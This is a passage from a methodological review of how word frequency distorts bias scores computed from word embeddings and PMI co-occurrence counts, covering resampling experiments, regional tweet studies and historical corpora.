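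$$s(w) = g(w) + k\,(\log_{10} f_w - 4.5)\,(\log_{10} f_{\text{she}} - \log_{10} f_{\text{he}})$$

Here $g(w)$ is the score the word would have if the pronouns were equally common, $f$ is a count, and $k$ sets the strength of the frequency effect. The value 4.5 puts the turning point at about 32,000 occurrences, within the range where the GloVe results changed direction. Suppose that $k$ is 0.03, that "war" occurs a million times with $g = -0.05$, and that "hostess" occurs 2,000 times with $g = +0.10$. These numbers are invented, but the pronoun counts are those of the experiment:

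| Occurrences of "he" | Score of "war" | Score of "hostess" |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 11.8 million | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| 1 million | −0.03 | +0.08 |
| 100,000 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
| 10,000 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

The score for "war" changes sign before it overtakes the score for "hostess", so a researcher would first get the direction of its gender bias wrong and later its rank relative to "hostess". In the formula, the scores of two target words of equal frequency shift by the same amount, so their order stays the same. Comparing "war" with another word that occurs about a million times would therefore be much safer than comparing it with "hostess", although real words will not follow the formula exactly.

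### Making "she" rarer instead

If frequency causes the shift, making "she" rarer should push scores the opposite way. Valentini and colleagues cut "she" to the same three levels while keeping "he" at almost 12 million. GloVe followed the same rule as before, with frequent words closer to "he" and rare words closer to "she". In SGNS, frequent words again moved away from the pronoun that had been made rarer, this time "she".

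FastText did not mirror its earlier result, and Valentini and colleagues say they "have no hypothesis" about why. One possible explanation is spelling. In the scheme of Bojanowski and colleagues, "he" has just two character sequences besides the whole word: "he" with the start mark and "he" with the end mark. When "he" becomes rare, words such as "head" and "the" keep training these sequences. "She" has five sequences besides the whole word, including one that also occurs in "published". Making "he" rarer may therefore change the FastText vectors differently from making "she" rarer.

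Spelling can't be necessary for the original FastText shift, because Valentini and colleagues found a similar shift with "rich" and "poor", which share no letter sequences. It could still explain why the reverse experiment came out differently. Making "rich" rarer instead of "poor" would test this. If FastText gave mirror-image results for that pair, the spelling of the pronouns would become a much more likely explanation.

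### Ethnicity and wealth

The tests on other kinds of bias compared "african" with "european" and "rich" with "poor". Valentini and colleagues chose these words partly because they are less ambiguous than alternatives such as "black" and "white". In the original Wikipedia, "european" occurs about 380,000 times, "african" about 234,000, "poor" about 162,000 and "rich" about 89,000. They set "european" and "poor" to a million, 100,000 and 10,000 occurrences by copying sentences at random for the highest level and deleting them for the other two.

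The scores for ethnicity (4,641 target words) and wealth (4,617) changed in each frequency range in much the same way as the gender scores. The effect is therefore not limited to pronouns, or to words as common as "he". A historian comparing how a text portrays rich and poor people would have the same problem and would probably be less likely to notice it, because few people would think to check whether "poor" is more common than "rich".

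### Did the contexts stay the same?

Valentini and colleagues conclude that gender scores can change substantially "even if the underlying distribution of co-occurrences remains constant". The distribution of words around "he" does stay constant on average, because the program chose sentences at random. A word that made up 0.01% of the text around "he" before the deletions should make up about 0.01% of it afterwards.

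But the estimate becomes much less precise. If we ignore the ends of sentences, a word with that share occurs near "he" about 24,000 times in the full Wikipedia, with a random error of less than 1%. When "he" has 10,000 occurrences, the expected number falls to 20 and the random error rises to about 22%. For a target word that occurs 1,000 times and has no special link to "he", the expected number falls from 139 to 0.12. The two words will then usually not co-occur at all, and GloVe ignores such pairs in training.

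Noise in the vector for "he" could explain the SGNS result, just as noise in the vectors for female terms could explain the male lean in shuffled text. If the noise lowers every cosine with "he" by 10%, a common target word with a cosine of 0.30 becomes 0.03 more female, while a rare one with a cosine of 0.10 becomes only 0.01 more female, which would hardly be visible. Noise can't explain the GloVe result in the same way, because GloVe's rare target words moved towards "he" as "he" became rarer.

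Wilson and Schakel's experiment with artificial words also shows that sampling error alone doesn't explain how vectors change with frequency. Among other words, they split "the" into 18 versions, which ranged from about 19 million occurrences down to about 145. The cosine between a version and the rarest one rose steadily as the version became rarer, so the vectors turned in a consistent direction. If only noise had changed them, two rare versions should have had little in common beyond what both shared with the most common one. However, the experiment used CBOW, and nobody has repeated it with GloVe or SGNS.

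Because "he" has a single vector in each corpus, an unlucky sample of sentences would affect the scores of all 4,384 targets together. The published confidence intervals describe only variation among target words, so they do not include this effect. Repeating each deletion with different random sentences would show how large it is. Chance is still unlikely to explain the main findings, since the SGNS and GloVe results were consistent for three word pairs and when "she" was cut instead of "he".

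Deleting sentences also changes the contexts of words other than "he". Up to 15% of Wikipedia's sentences contain "he", and removing nearly all of them also removes many uses of "his" and "him". A target word used mostly about men loses a large part of its contexts, and the rest are less about men. Part of a shift towards female could therefore correctly reflect the changed text. The gender test had over 200 fewer target words left than the other two, which suggests that its deletions changed the frequencies of more words.

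The tests on ethnicity and wealth are the best reason to think that the loss of other text explains only a small part of the change in gender scores. At most 0.5% of sentences contain "european" and 0.2% contain "poor", so deleting those sentences leaves nearly all of the other text intact, yet the scores still changed in a similar way. A cleaner experiment on gender would replace "he" with a made-up word in randomly chosen sentences, as Wilson and Schakel did with other words, instead of deleting those sentences. Making "he" rarer in a shuffled corpus would also work, because target words there have no male contexts to lose.

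### Which method is most affected

Valentini and colleagues consider GloVe the most affected, and their evidence is fairly good. It is the only one of the three methods in which frequent and rare words moved in opposite directions, which distorts a ranking of words by gender the most. This happened whichever pronoun they made rarer. GloVe also stood out in the earlier measurements of cosine by frequency bin for drawing words of similar frequency together.

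FastText is worse than SGNS for deciding whether a single word leans male or female, because all its scores can end up on the same side of zero. SGNS may be worse for comparing words with one another, because the shift in its scores depends more on the target word's frequency. Any conclusion about FastText is less certain because the result for "she" is unexplained. FastText's smaller male majority among common English words does not show that it resists frequency effects.

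Several features of the study limit how far the ranking generalizes. Valentini and colleagues compared the methods using graphs of average scores, without measuring the distortion in each one. A shift of 0.05 in cosine matters more in a method whose scores vary little than in one whose scores vary widely. The resampling experiments used a single corpus, in English, with default settings. The Glasgow words are ordinary ones that people could rate, but most words in the Wikipedia vocabulary occur fewer than 1,000 times, and many of these are probably names and technical terms.

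Researchers who use SGNS still can't ignore frequency, because social scientists often study common words, and those are the words whose gender scores shift in SGNS. The result supports checking the frequencies of the gender terms more than it supports switching methods.

### Choosing gender terms of equal frequency

Valentini and colleagues propose choosing lists of female and male words with similar average frequencies, so that frequency no longer systematically shifts the score towards one gender. They did not test this, but there is a strong argument for it in the simplest case, a shuffled corpus in which "she" and "he" occur equally often. SGNS and GloVe ignore spelling, so swapping the two words would make no difference on average. Every target word must therefore have an expected score of zero, whatever its own frequency. The argument is weaker for real text, because frequency could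 affect a word with narrow contexts more than one with broad contexts.

The same reasoning applies to longer lists, but only if each female term has a male term of about the same frequency. Matching the lists' average frequencies is not enough, because one very common and one very rare term can have the same average as two terms of medium frequency, and their errors may not cancel.

The Wikipedia counts from the first study by Valentini and colleagues contain a short list that comes close:

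| Female term | Occurrences | Male term | Occurrences |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| girl | 141,616 | boy | 124,326 |
| sister | 179,511 | male | 181,471 |
| female | 282,159 | brother | 287,544 |

The biggest difference is 14%. The gender score averages each list separately, so paired terms such as "sister" and "male" don't need to match in meaning, though they would for RIPA with several pairs.

Matching all eight male terms with eight female terms is so difficult because of the other five on each side. If both groups are sorted from rarest to most common, every male term is more than twice as common as the female term in the same position. At the rare end, "man" occurs 78 times as often as "hers". At the common end, "he" occurs 3.2 times as often as "her". Substituting other nouns might fix the middle of the list, but no choice of female terms would match "he" and "his", so they would have to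 be left out.

Leaving out the pronouns changes what the score measures. "Female" and "male" are common in texts about animals and populations, and "sister" and "brother" mostly belong to family life. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) tested how the choice of words affects such scores. They used six published lists of words for women to measure whether book reviews portrayed women unpleasantly, training SGNS on reviews of romances and on reviews of history and biography. The lists agreed fairly well for romance but varied widely for history and biography, so the two genres looked alike with some lists and very different with others. A frequency-matched list could therefore remove the error caused by frequency but introduce another, so a researcher should compare its results with those of at least one other list.

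Antoniak and Mimno collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited studies of bias and found that tests for word frequency were "rare or non-existent". Seven of the studies reused lists from earlier research. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but a list that is balanced in one corpus may be unbalanced in another, so researchers have to count the terms again in each new corpus.

### Copying sentences to balance the counts

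Valentini and colleagues instead propose keeping the words and changing the corpus, by copying randomly chosen documents before training until the two sides are equally frequent. This is easy for a single pair such as "she" and "he". It would take an average of 3.4 copies of each sentence with "she", or slightly more, because some of those sentences also contain "he".

Copying sentences to make one word more common also makes the other words in them more common. In the wealth experiment, raising "poor" to a million occurrences made "rich" about a quarter more common, because the two words often appear together. If sentences with "she" were copied, words used mostly about women would gain the most, and their own frequencies affect their scores. A woman's surname that occurred 40 times, always in a sentence with "she", would reach about 134 occurrences, pass the minimum count of 100 and enter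 the vocabulary.

Copying also adds no new information. To make "hers" as common as "man", a program would need 78 copies of each sentence containing "hers". A word that occurred next to "hers" once would then have 78 co-occurrences with it, and GloVe would raise the weight of that pair from 0.03 to 0.83. Words that never occurred near "hers" would still have no co-occurrences with it. The higher count would make the vector for "hers" look more reliable, but the vector would still be based on the same few thousand sentences. Deleting sentences with "he" avoids this problem but discards text that a researcher with a small corpus needs.

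Valentini and colleagues warn that balancing all the terms at once can be challenging when there are eight on each side. Copying a sentence to make "hers" more frequent may also add a "she" or a "his". Survey statisticians have a similar problem when they weight a sample to match a census on age, sex and region at once, and they adjust the weights repeatedly until all the totals match. Something similar should work for sentences, since many contain only one gender term. The main difficulty is keeping the weights moderate, because the rarest terms need the largest ones.

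The resampling results don't directly support either remedy, because they include no corpus between the one where "he" is 3.4 times as common as "she" and the one where "she" is 3.4 times as common as "he". The closest to a balanced comparison is in the wealth experiment, where one corpus has 100,000 occurrences of "poor" and about 87,000 of "rich", but the true scores there are unknown. Shuffling the words of a balanced corpus would give a known answer, because the average score should then be zero in every frequency bin. That is almost certain to hold for a single pair in SGNS or GloVe. The useful test would have eight terms on each side, matched in frequency only on average, because researchers are most likely to use that version.

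## Comparing bias between places and periods

Many studies compare bias scores from different corpora, such as tweets from different cities or books from different decades. These comparisons are unreliable if word frequency distorts the score more in some corpora than in others. Corpora differ in how often they mention women or minorities, so the distortion can vary with the same social differences that the researchers want to explain.

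The clearest case concerns race. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) found that WEAT scores from local tweets correlated with five measures of racial attitudes and segregation across the United States. The correlations mostly faded when the researchers accounted for how often the tweets contained Black names.

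### Tweets from 214 metropolitan areas

The tweets came from random samples of Twitter between 2010 and 2014. A program assigned each tweet to a place by its coordinates or by the location in the user's profile, and dropped retweets. Of 384 metropolitan areas, 214 had at least 500,000 tweets each, and those areas supplied 1.12 billion tweets in total.

Half a million tweets is not much text for training word vectors, so van Loon and colleagues started from a shared model. They trained the CBOW version of word2vec on more than a million tweets drawn equally from all areas. For each area, they then continued training on 500,000 local tweets, which moved the vectors from national towards local usage. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

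The WEAT compared typically Black and White first names with pleasant and unpleasant words, using word lists from Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. A higher score means more anti-Black bias. Implicit bias is the average Implicit Association Test result among people in the area who took the test online, and explicit bias is how much warmer those people said they felt towards White Americans than towards Black Americans. Racial resentment and opposition to affirmative action come from surveys of White respondents. Segregation is the share of one group that would have to move for both groups to be spread evenly.

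The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome changes when the WEAT score rises by one standard deviation. Results marked "ns" are not statistically significant.

| Outcome | No controls | Standard controls | Black share of population | Black share of names |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 (ns) |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.10 (ns) |
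| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.09 (ns) | −0.05 (ns) |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.12 (ns) | −0.08 (ns) |
| Segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 (ns) | −0.12 (ns) |

The standard controls are poverty, population, density, education, rural households and region. With only these controls, the link between WEAT scores and implicit bias appears solid, and a researcher who had collected only the first two outcomes could easily have published it as proof that the WEAT works. But the other three outcomes are related to WEAT scores in the opposite direction from the one expected. For example, WEAT scores were less anti-Black in areas where White people expressed more racial resentment.

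### From rare names to unpleasant words

Van Loon and colleagues explain the correlations by combining two known patterns. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and common words tend to have similar vectors. A rare name may therefore be closer to unpleasant words regardless of what people write about those who have it. Where few Black Americans live, tweets contain few Black names, and the WEAT measures more anti-Black bias. The Black share of the population explains over half of the variation in the Black share of names.

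The same explanation can account for the outcomes that point the wrong way. If $W$ is the WEAT score, $Y$ the outcome and $N$ the Black share of names, the coefficient after controlling for $N$ is

$$\beta = \frac{r_{WY} - r_{WN}\,r_{NY}}{1 - r_{WN}^2}$$

where each $r$ is a correlation. Suppose that the WEAT score and the name share correlate at −0.5 (an invented figure). For the coefficient for implicit bias to fall from 0.23 to 0.06, the name share must correlate with implicit bias at about −0.37. For racial resentment to go from −0.19 to −0.05, the correlation must be about +0.31. Implicit bias is thus lower, and racial resentment higher, where Black names are common. Part of the reason may be who answered, because the implicit test includes Black participants and the resentment survey does not.

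Van Loon and colleagues did not test the two steps of their explanation separately. They could have chosen pleasant and unpleasant words of equal frequency, which should remove most of the link between the WEAT score and the name share. The shared model may also contribute to this link. A name that occurs only ten times in the local tweets hardly moves from its national position, so the score of an area with few Black names partly reflects how the rest of the country uses those names.

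### What the regression can prove

In the regression, the WEAT scores add little information about these outcomes beyond a simple count of names, though they may still add something. With 214 areas, a coefficient of 0.06 has a margin of error of roughly 0.14, so the true value could be zero or nearly as high as the original 0.23. For segregation, the coefficient is −0.12 with any of the three sets of controls, so name frequency explains that correlation no better than poverty and region do.

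A regression also cannot be used to determine whether name frequency distorts the vectors or is only correlated with a real difference in language. People in areas with few Black residents might write about Black people more negatively, in which case controlling for name frequency would remove real bias along with the error. Controlling for the name share reduces the coefficients for implicit and explicit bias more than controlling for the population share does, which favours an explanation based on word counts. But the name share comes from the same tweets as the WEAT score, so it may also be a better measure of how much contact local Twitter users have with Black people.

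The regression alone is not enough to support Van Loon and colleagues' claim that the measured bias is "a complete methodological artifact". The resampling experiments with "he", "european" and "poor" changed scores by changing word counts, which makes the frequency explanation more credible, but they did not include CBOW. A direct test would delete or copy tweets until Black and White names had the same relative frequency in every area, then retrain the vectors. If the correlations disappeared, frequency would be the cause.

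### Pronouns in a century of books

Comparisons of gender bias between places could have a similar problem. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, which reports stronger stereotypes in richer and more individualistic countries, uses FastText vectors from Wikipedia in 82 languages and from web pages in 75. It scores contrasts such as career against family, which cancels out any shift that affects all words equally, but not a shift that depends on how frequent the career and family words are. The size of that frequency-dependent shift could vary with how often each language's texts mention women.

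The frequency gap is easier to trace over time. According to the Associated Press (2012), three university researchers counted pronouns in nearly 1.2 million texts from Google Books. They found about 3.5 male pronouns for every female one until 1950. The ratio peaked at around 4.5 in the mid-1960s, then fell to 3 by 1975 and below 2 by 2005. In Wikipedia in 2021, the ratio was 3.2.

A fall from 4.5 to 2 is much smaller than the changes in the resampling experiments. On a logarithmic scale, it is about a third of the change from the original Wikipedia to the version with a million occurrences of "he". The fall could still matter, because the historical changes in gender scores are small too.

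The researchers linked the narrowing gap to the rising status of women. As with the tweets, a word count that can distort the score also changes with the social trend being studied. If a gender score changes along with women's employment, the cause may be what the books say about working women, the pronoun counts, or both.

### Occupations since 1910

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, calculated gender scores for occupations from word vectors for each decade from 1910 to 1990. Each score measures how much closer an occupation's vector is, in straight-line distance, to the average female vector than to the average male one. They checked the scores against US census figures, surveys of stereotypes and vectors from another training method. None of these checks held the frequencies of the gender terms constant. Their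 main analysis did set a minimum word frequency, which excluded, for example, 70 of 300 adjectives.

Of their findings, the level of bias is the most vulnerable to distortion by word frequency. In every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to the male words, which Garg and colleagues describe as an additional bias against women. The shuffled Wikipedia showed that such a shift can arise without any meaningful contexts. The preprint of the same title, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017), described evenly split occupations as roughly neutral in each decade, but it measured women's share of an occupation differently. The point that counts as neutral therefore depends on the analysis as well as on the vectors. Garg and colleagues left the corresponding figures for ethnic groups out of the main discussion because large differences in population made them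 hard to interpret. The gender figures need similar caution because the word counts are unequal.

Word frequency is less likely to distort the trend in measured bias than its level, but it could still distort both. Occupations leaned male on average, and this lean shrank steadily from the 1950s to the 1990s. The gap between male and female pronoun counts widened until the mid-1960s, which should have strengthened the lean if the historical vectors behave like those from Wikipedia. Pronoun counts therefore don't easily explain the first part of the trend. After that, the gap narrowed while more women took paid work, and either change could have reduced the lean.

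Two of their other results suggest that the pronoun gap did not dominate the scores:

- Women's share of an occupation explained 23.6% of the variation in scores across all decades together. Adding a separate constant for each decade, which would absorb a shift common to all occupations, raised this only to 29.8%. The difference could understate such a shift, because women's share also rose over time.
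- Adjectives that people rated as neutral leaned male by about 0.015 in the 1970s and 0.027 in the 1990s, although the pronoun gap had narrowed. The ratings came from two different surveys, which may explain part of the increase.

Ranking occupations within one decade is safer still. All occupations in that decade are compared with the same gender terms, so a uniform shift in scores cannot change their order. In Google News vectors, women's share of an occupation explained half of the variation in bias scores, and in the historical vectors it explained at least 12% in every decade. The frequency of an occupation's name could still affect its rank, for example if the words for male-dominated jobs are more common. Adding the logarithm of each name's count to the regression would address this.

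### Family, career, science and arts since 1800

*Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time* (Jones, Amin and colleagues, 2019) studied English-language books from 1800 to 2000, using SGNS vectors for each decade and the same sixteen gender terms as Caliskan and colleagues. Family and arts leaned female, while career and science leaned male. The average size of the four associations, ignoring their direction, fell from 0.054 to 0.019.

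In their supplement, Jones and colleagues repeated the analysis without "Shakespeare", "Einstein" and "NASA", and the results changed little. They also measured the trends for 1,000 sets of randomly chosen words and found that the gender trends were unusually large by comparison. This second check rules out ordinary drift in the vectors, but not an effect of the frequency gap between "she" and "he", because random words do not share the frequency history of those pronouns. They used frequency only to drop words that occurred fewer than 500 times in a decade.

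The pattern of the results is more reassuring than these checks. Family and arts moved towards male by about 0.0015 and 0.0017 per decade, while career and science moved towards female by 0.0016 and 0.0008. A narrowing pronoun gap that shifted all words equally towards female could not make the two sides converge, because family and arts would also lean more female.

A shift that depends on the target word's frequency is harder to rule out. Career words such as "management" and "professional" have probably become more common since 1800. In the shuffled Wikipedia, more common words leaned more male, so such a shift might have hidden part of the reported trend for careers. It could have exaggerated the trend for family words if they became more common too.

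Random errors could also exaggerate the fall from 0.054 to 0.019. Both figures are averages of absolute values, so random errors raise them instead of cancelling out. These errors are larger where there is less text, and the early decades probably had far fewer books. The trends in the four separate domains avoid this problem because they use signed values.

Jones and colleagues also looked at male and female associations separately. Women's association with careers and men's association with family increased, but women's association with family and men's with careers stayed about the same. They conclude that each gender gained new associations without losing the old ones. This conclusion is more vulnerable to distortion than their finding of convergence, because it relies on the cosines themselves rather than on differences between them. Anything that makes all vectors more similar over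 time, such as more text, could hide a real decline in the old associations.

Controlling for the pronoun ratio by regression would not help much in a study by decade, because there are only nine or twenty data points, compared with the 214 areas Van Loon and colleagues had, and most of the relevant quantities change together. Balancing the gender terms in each decade's text before training would separate the explanations better.

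### Resampling the word lists in Japan

*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* trained a separate SGNS model for each year and analysed 1900 to 1998. It scored 85 words for home, 551 for work and 35 for politics against twenty pairs of gender terms. The work and politics words shifted toward the male terms before 1945 and toward the female terms afterwards, while the home words showed no significant trend in either period.

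The study measured uncertainty with a bootstrap. For each year, it randomly resampled the word lists 1,000 times, leaving out some words and repeating others, and recalculated the scores. This tests whether a result depends on a few unusual words. It does not correct for frequency, because every resample uses the same vectors and has roughly the same frequency gap between the male and female terms. If the female terms became more common after 1945, nearly all 1,000 resamples would show the resulting shift in scores.

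The published confidence intervals are also surprisingly narrow, too small to see in the graphs. If the scores of the 35 politics words had a standard deviation of 0.03, the choice of words would give a margin of error of about 0.01, nearly as large as the entire prewar change for politics, which was about 0.012.

Comparing domains offers better protection. After 1945, the yearly trend rose by 0.00033 for work, 0.00050 for politics and 0.00014 for home, though the rise for home was not significant. Even if the whole rise for home came from the gender terms, subtracting it would leave more than half of the rise for work and almost three quarters of the rise for politics. This reasoning holds only if the three sets of words are about equally common, because in SGNS the shift depends on the target word's frequency. The source data include yearly counts, so researchers could check this and whether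 the gender terms changed in frequency around 1945.

The amount of text also dropped sharply in 1945 and again from about 1970, when copyright limited which works were available. Years with less text produced poorer vectors. The study mentions low frequency only as a source of unstable scores for occupations. When it pooled 18 occupations over many years, those scores had a correlation of 0.364 with women's share of the jobs. No single occupation showed a significant correlation, so the result is better evidence for differences between occupations than for changes over time.

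### Comparing words of similar frequency

Guilbeault and Desikan control for frequency directly. They found that abstract words lean more male than concrete ones, and this held for single words after the control. It also held within each fifth of the vocabulary when words were ranked by frequency. When they also controlled for seven other properties, including length, number of meanings and part of speech, the association between male scores and concreteness became slightly stronger, at −0.099. It remained negative in 11 of the 12 models.

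The controls mattered much more for phrases. The association was −0.252 without controls and −0.106 with all of them. The frequency, length and part of speech of the words in each phrase explained roughly half of the original association. Frequency may therefore distort results for one set of targets even if it made no difference for another.

Repeating the analysis within each fifth of the vocabulary by frequency avoids the usual regression assumption that the effect of frequency is linear. In the resampling experiments, GloVe scores moved in opposite directions for common and rare words, and a single regression coefficient could average these movements to almost zero. But frequency can still vary widely within a fifth of a 40,000-word vocabulary. The 8,000 most common words in Wikipedia range from over 10,000 occurrences to many millions. Narrower groups of common words would give a stricter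 test.

Both methods deal with the frequency of the target words and leave the gender terms as they are. Guilbeault and Desikan used five pairs of gender terms, including "he" and "she", without matching their frequencies. This matters little for their question, because they compare abstract and concrete words within the same model. It would matter if they were measuring how male the average word is, or whether it was more male in 1960 than in 2000.

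## Measuring gender bias from co-occurrence counts

Researchers can also measure gender bias without training vectors, by counting how often a word occurs near female and male terms. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2023) turns these counts into a score based on PMI, which compares how often two words co-occur to how often they would by chance. The score shows no clear trend with word frequency, even in the shuffled Wikipedia. However, it is noisy for rare words and misses associations that are only indirect.

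### How the word frequencies cancel

The score is the target word's PMI with the female terms minus its PMI with the male terms. Each list counts as a single unit, so $p(w,A)$ is the probability that the target $w$ co-occurs with any of the female terms $A$, and $B$ stands for the male terms:

$$\log\frac{p(w,A)}{p(w)\,p(A)}-\log\frac{p(w,B)}{p(w)\,p(B)}=\log\frac{p(w,A)/p(A)}{p(w,B)/p(B)}=\log\frac{p(w|A)}{p(w|B)}$$

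The target's frequency, $p(w)$, appears in both fractions and cancels. Dividing $p(w,A)$ by $p(A)$ gives $p(w|A)$, the target's share of the words near female terms. Randomly deleting sentences that contain "he", as in the resampling experiments, does not change a word's share of the text near "he" on average. RIPA is meant to estimate the same log ratio, but does so only under the assumptions of the 2019 proof.

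In the 2014 Wikipedia, "nurse" scores 1.3172. Since $e^{1.3172}$ is 3.73, "nurse" is about 3.7 times as likely to occur near a female term as near a male one. A difference between two cosine similarities can't be interpreted this directly.

Treating each list as a unit gives more weight to frequent gender terms, because every occurrence counts equally. "Hers" makes up less than 0.1% of the female occurrences in the 2021 Wikipedia, so it hardly affects the score. Pronouns make up 86% of the female occurrences and 94% of the male ones, so the score mostly compares "she" and "her" with "he", "his" and "him".

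The two lists still differ in their mix of pronouns and nouns, which can distort the score. Suppose a zoological term makes up the same share of the text near female nouns, such as "female", as near male nouns, and never occurs near a pronoun. Because nouns make up 13.5% of the occurrences of female terms but only 6.4% of those of male terms, the zoological term would score +0.75, or about twice as likely near female terms, even though the text has no gender bias. The score corrects for the total frequency of each list but not for the relative frequencies of the terms within it. Using a single pair of terms avoids this problem.

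### A confidence interval for each word

The counts also show how far chance could have affected a score. This invented example gives "nurse" about the same score as in Wikipedia:

| | "nurse" | Other words | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Near female terms | 373 | 999,627 | 1,000,000 |
| Near male terms | 300 | 2,999,700 | 3,000,000 |

The ratio of the two shares is 3.73. Statisticians more often work with the odds ratio, which divides by the count of other words instead of the total:

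$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{373/999{,}627}{300/2{,}999{,}700}\approx 3.73$$

The two ratios nearly coincide because any one word is a tiny part of the text around the gender terms. The logarithm of an odds ratio has a well-known standard error, which here depends almost entirely on the two small counts:

$$\mathrm{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{373}+\frac{1}{300}}\approx 0.078$$

A 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from 1.16 to 1.47, which means the word is an estimated 3.2 to 4.3 times as likely near female terms as near male terms. With 4 and 3 co-occurrences instead of 373 and 300, the score would be 1.39 and the interval would run from −0.11 to 2.88, which includes zero.

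These intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats every co-occurrence as independent. In "the nurse said she had lost her keys", one "nurse" co-occurs with two female terms, and an article about one nurse may repeat the pattern dozens of times. If co-occurrences came in groups of four, the true standard error would be about twice as large. In *First Women, Second Sex*, Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer (2015) used PMI to compare the introductions of Wikipedia biographies of men and women. They largely avoided such repetition by counting each word once per biography. A researcher using window counts could estimate the intervals by resampling whole articles and recalculating the score each time.

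Studies of word vectors usually test significance by reshuffling the gender terms between the two lists. In a test on first names in Wikipedia, this method found only one name with an SGNS score significantly different from zero, even at a lenient 10% level, while most of the PMI scores were significant based on their confidence intervals. Valentini and colleagues explain that the two methods capture different kinds of variation. Reshuffling tests whether the result depends on which terms are on which list, while the PMI interval shows whether the result could come from random variation in the text. The larger number of significant names therefore does not make PMI the more accurate measure. The PMI interval also does not show whether another list of gender terms would give a different result. But it can be calculated with only one term on each list, when reshuffling cannot estimate uncertainty.

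### Agreement with jobs, names and ratings

To check the score against outside data, Valentini and colleagues compared it with the percentage of women in 44 US occupations, the percentage of women among people with each of 50 androgynous first names, and the Glasgow ratings of how feminine words are. They used the 2014 Wikipedia and a larger collection of film and television subtitles, with the usual sixteen gender terms. These are the correlations:

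| Corpus | Comparison | PMI | GloVe | SGNS |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wikipedia | Occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | Names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | Glasgow ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles | Occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | Names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles | Glasgow ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

An earlier version of the paper, *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (2021), reported the same PMI correlations for occupations and names in Wikipedia, but gave 0.71 and 0.75 for both GloVe and SGNS. The revision does not change the conclusion that the three methods perform about equally well. With 44 occupations, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.5 to 0.8, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

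The Glasgow comparison is more precise because it covers over 4,600 words. GloVe has the lowest correlation there in both corpora, possibly because its scores depend most on word frequency, which varies widely among the Glasgow words. The study did not test this explanation.

Valentini and colleagues also calculated weighted correlations, in which words with more certain scores count for more. In the Glasgow comparison on Wikipedia, weighting lowered the correlation for PMI to 0.44 and raised it to 0.59 for GloVe and 0.66 for SGNS. These figures do not compare the methods on equal terms, because the PMI weights are larger for words with many co-occurrences, while the vector weights are larger for words whose scores are consistent across the individual gender terms.

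These correlations cannot show whether the scores have the right zero point, because adding the same amount to every word's score would leave the correlations unchanged.

### PMI scores in the shuffled Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues tested PMI on the 2021 Wikipedia, both in its original order and shuffled. In the original text, PMI scores were slightly male in every frequency bin, with small effect sizes and no clear trend. Scores varied more among rare words, as expected from their small counts. In the shuffled text, GloVe and SGNS scores became strongly male for common words, but the average PMI score was slightly male in every bin and roughly constant across frequencies.

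This is the best evidence that the frequency trend comes from the vectors, because the PMI scores use the same text, gender terms and window. The small male lean still needs an explanation. Valentini and colleagues suggest that bias measures pick up the greater frequency of male terms, but their evidence for this covers only vectors. That frequency cancels in the PMI formula, so it could affect the scores only through the way researchers estimate the probabilities.

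Word frequency can distort the score through the logarithm of small counts. Random variation lowers the average logarithm of a count, because a shortfall reduces the logarithm by more than an equal excess raises it. The drop is about $1/(2\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the expected count. In the shuffled Wikipedia, a word with 100 occurrences should have about 10 female terms and 29 male terms among its neighbours, ignoring the ends of sentences. The average logarithm therefore falls more for the female count, which shifts the score by about 0.04 towards male. After averaging over five copies, the effect size would be about −0.2, which fits the reported results for rare words.

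The same calculation fails for common words. At 10,000 occurrences, the shift is below 0.001 and the effect size is only −0.02. But chance variation is so small among very common words that even a tiny offset could produce a visible effect size. For a word with a million occurrences, an offset of 0.0005 would give an effect size of −0.3, although it would change the likelihood ratio by just 0.05%. Such an offset would hardly matter in practice, and we don't know where it might come from.

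### Zero counts and the average word

Smoothing could also shift the scores. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so researchers add a small constant to the counts. Valentini and colleagues added 0.01 in the shuffling study and 0.5 in the comparison with jobs and names. Adding 0.01 hardly matters in shuffled text, because almost every word in the vocabulary occurs near some female term by chance. In real text, a rare technical word may never occur near one, so the constant could affect its score more.

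The constant can bias scores toward either gender. Suppose it is added once to each list's count, and there is three times as much text near male terms as near female ones. A word that never occurs near any gender term then has only the constant as its count on both sides, but the female count is divided by a smaller total. The word scores +1.1, meaning three times as likely near female terms. A neutral word with an expected one female and three male co-occurrences would score −1.1 on average with a constant of 0.01, because the female count is often zero. With a constant of 0.5, its average would be about +0.2.

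A constant of 0.5 also offsets most of the loss from taking logarithms when counts are moderate, so repeating the shuffling experiment with it would be an easy way to test that explanation. Another option is to leave out words with too few co-occurrences. Graells-Garrido and colleagues kept only words that appeared in at least 1% of men's or women's biographies, because PMI gives too much weight to very rare words.

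Part of the lean in the original Wikipedia may also be real. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the mixes of words near female and male terms, and $p$ is the mix in the whole corpus, the average score weighted by word frequency is

$$\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w|A)}{p(w|B)} = D(p\,\|\,p_B)-D(p\,\|\,p_A)$$

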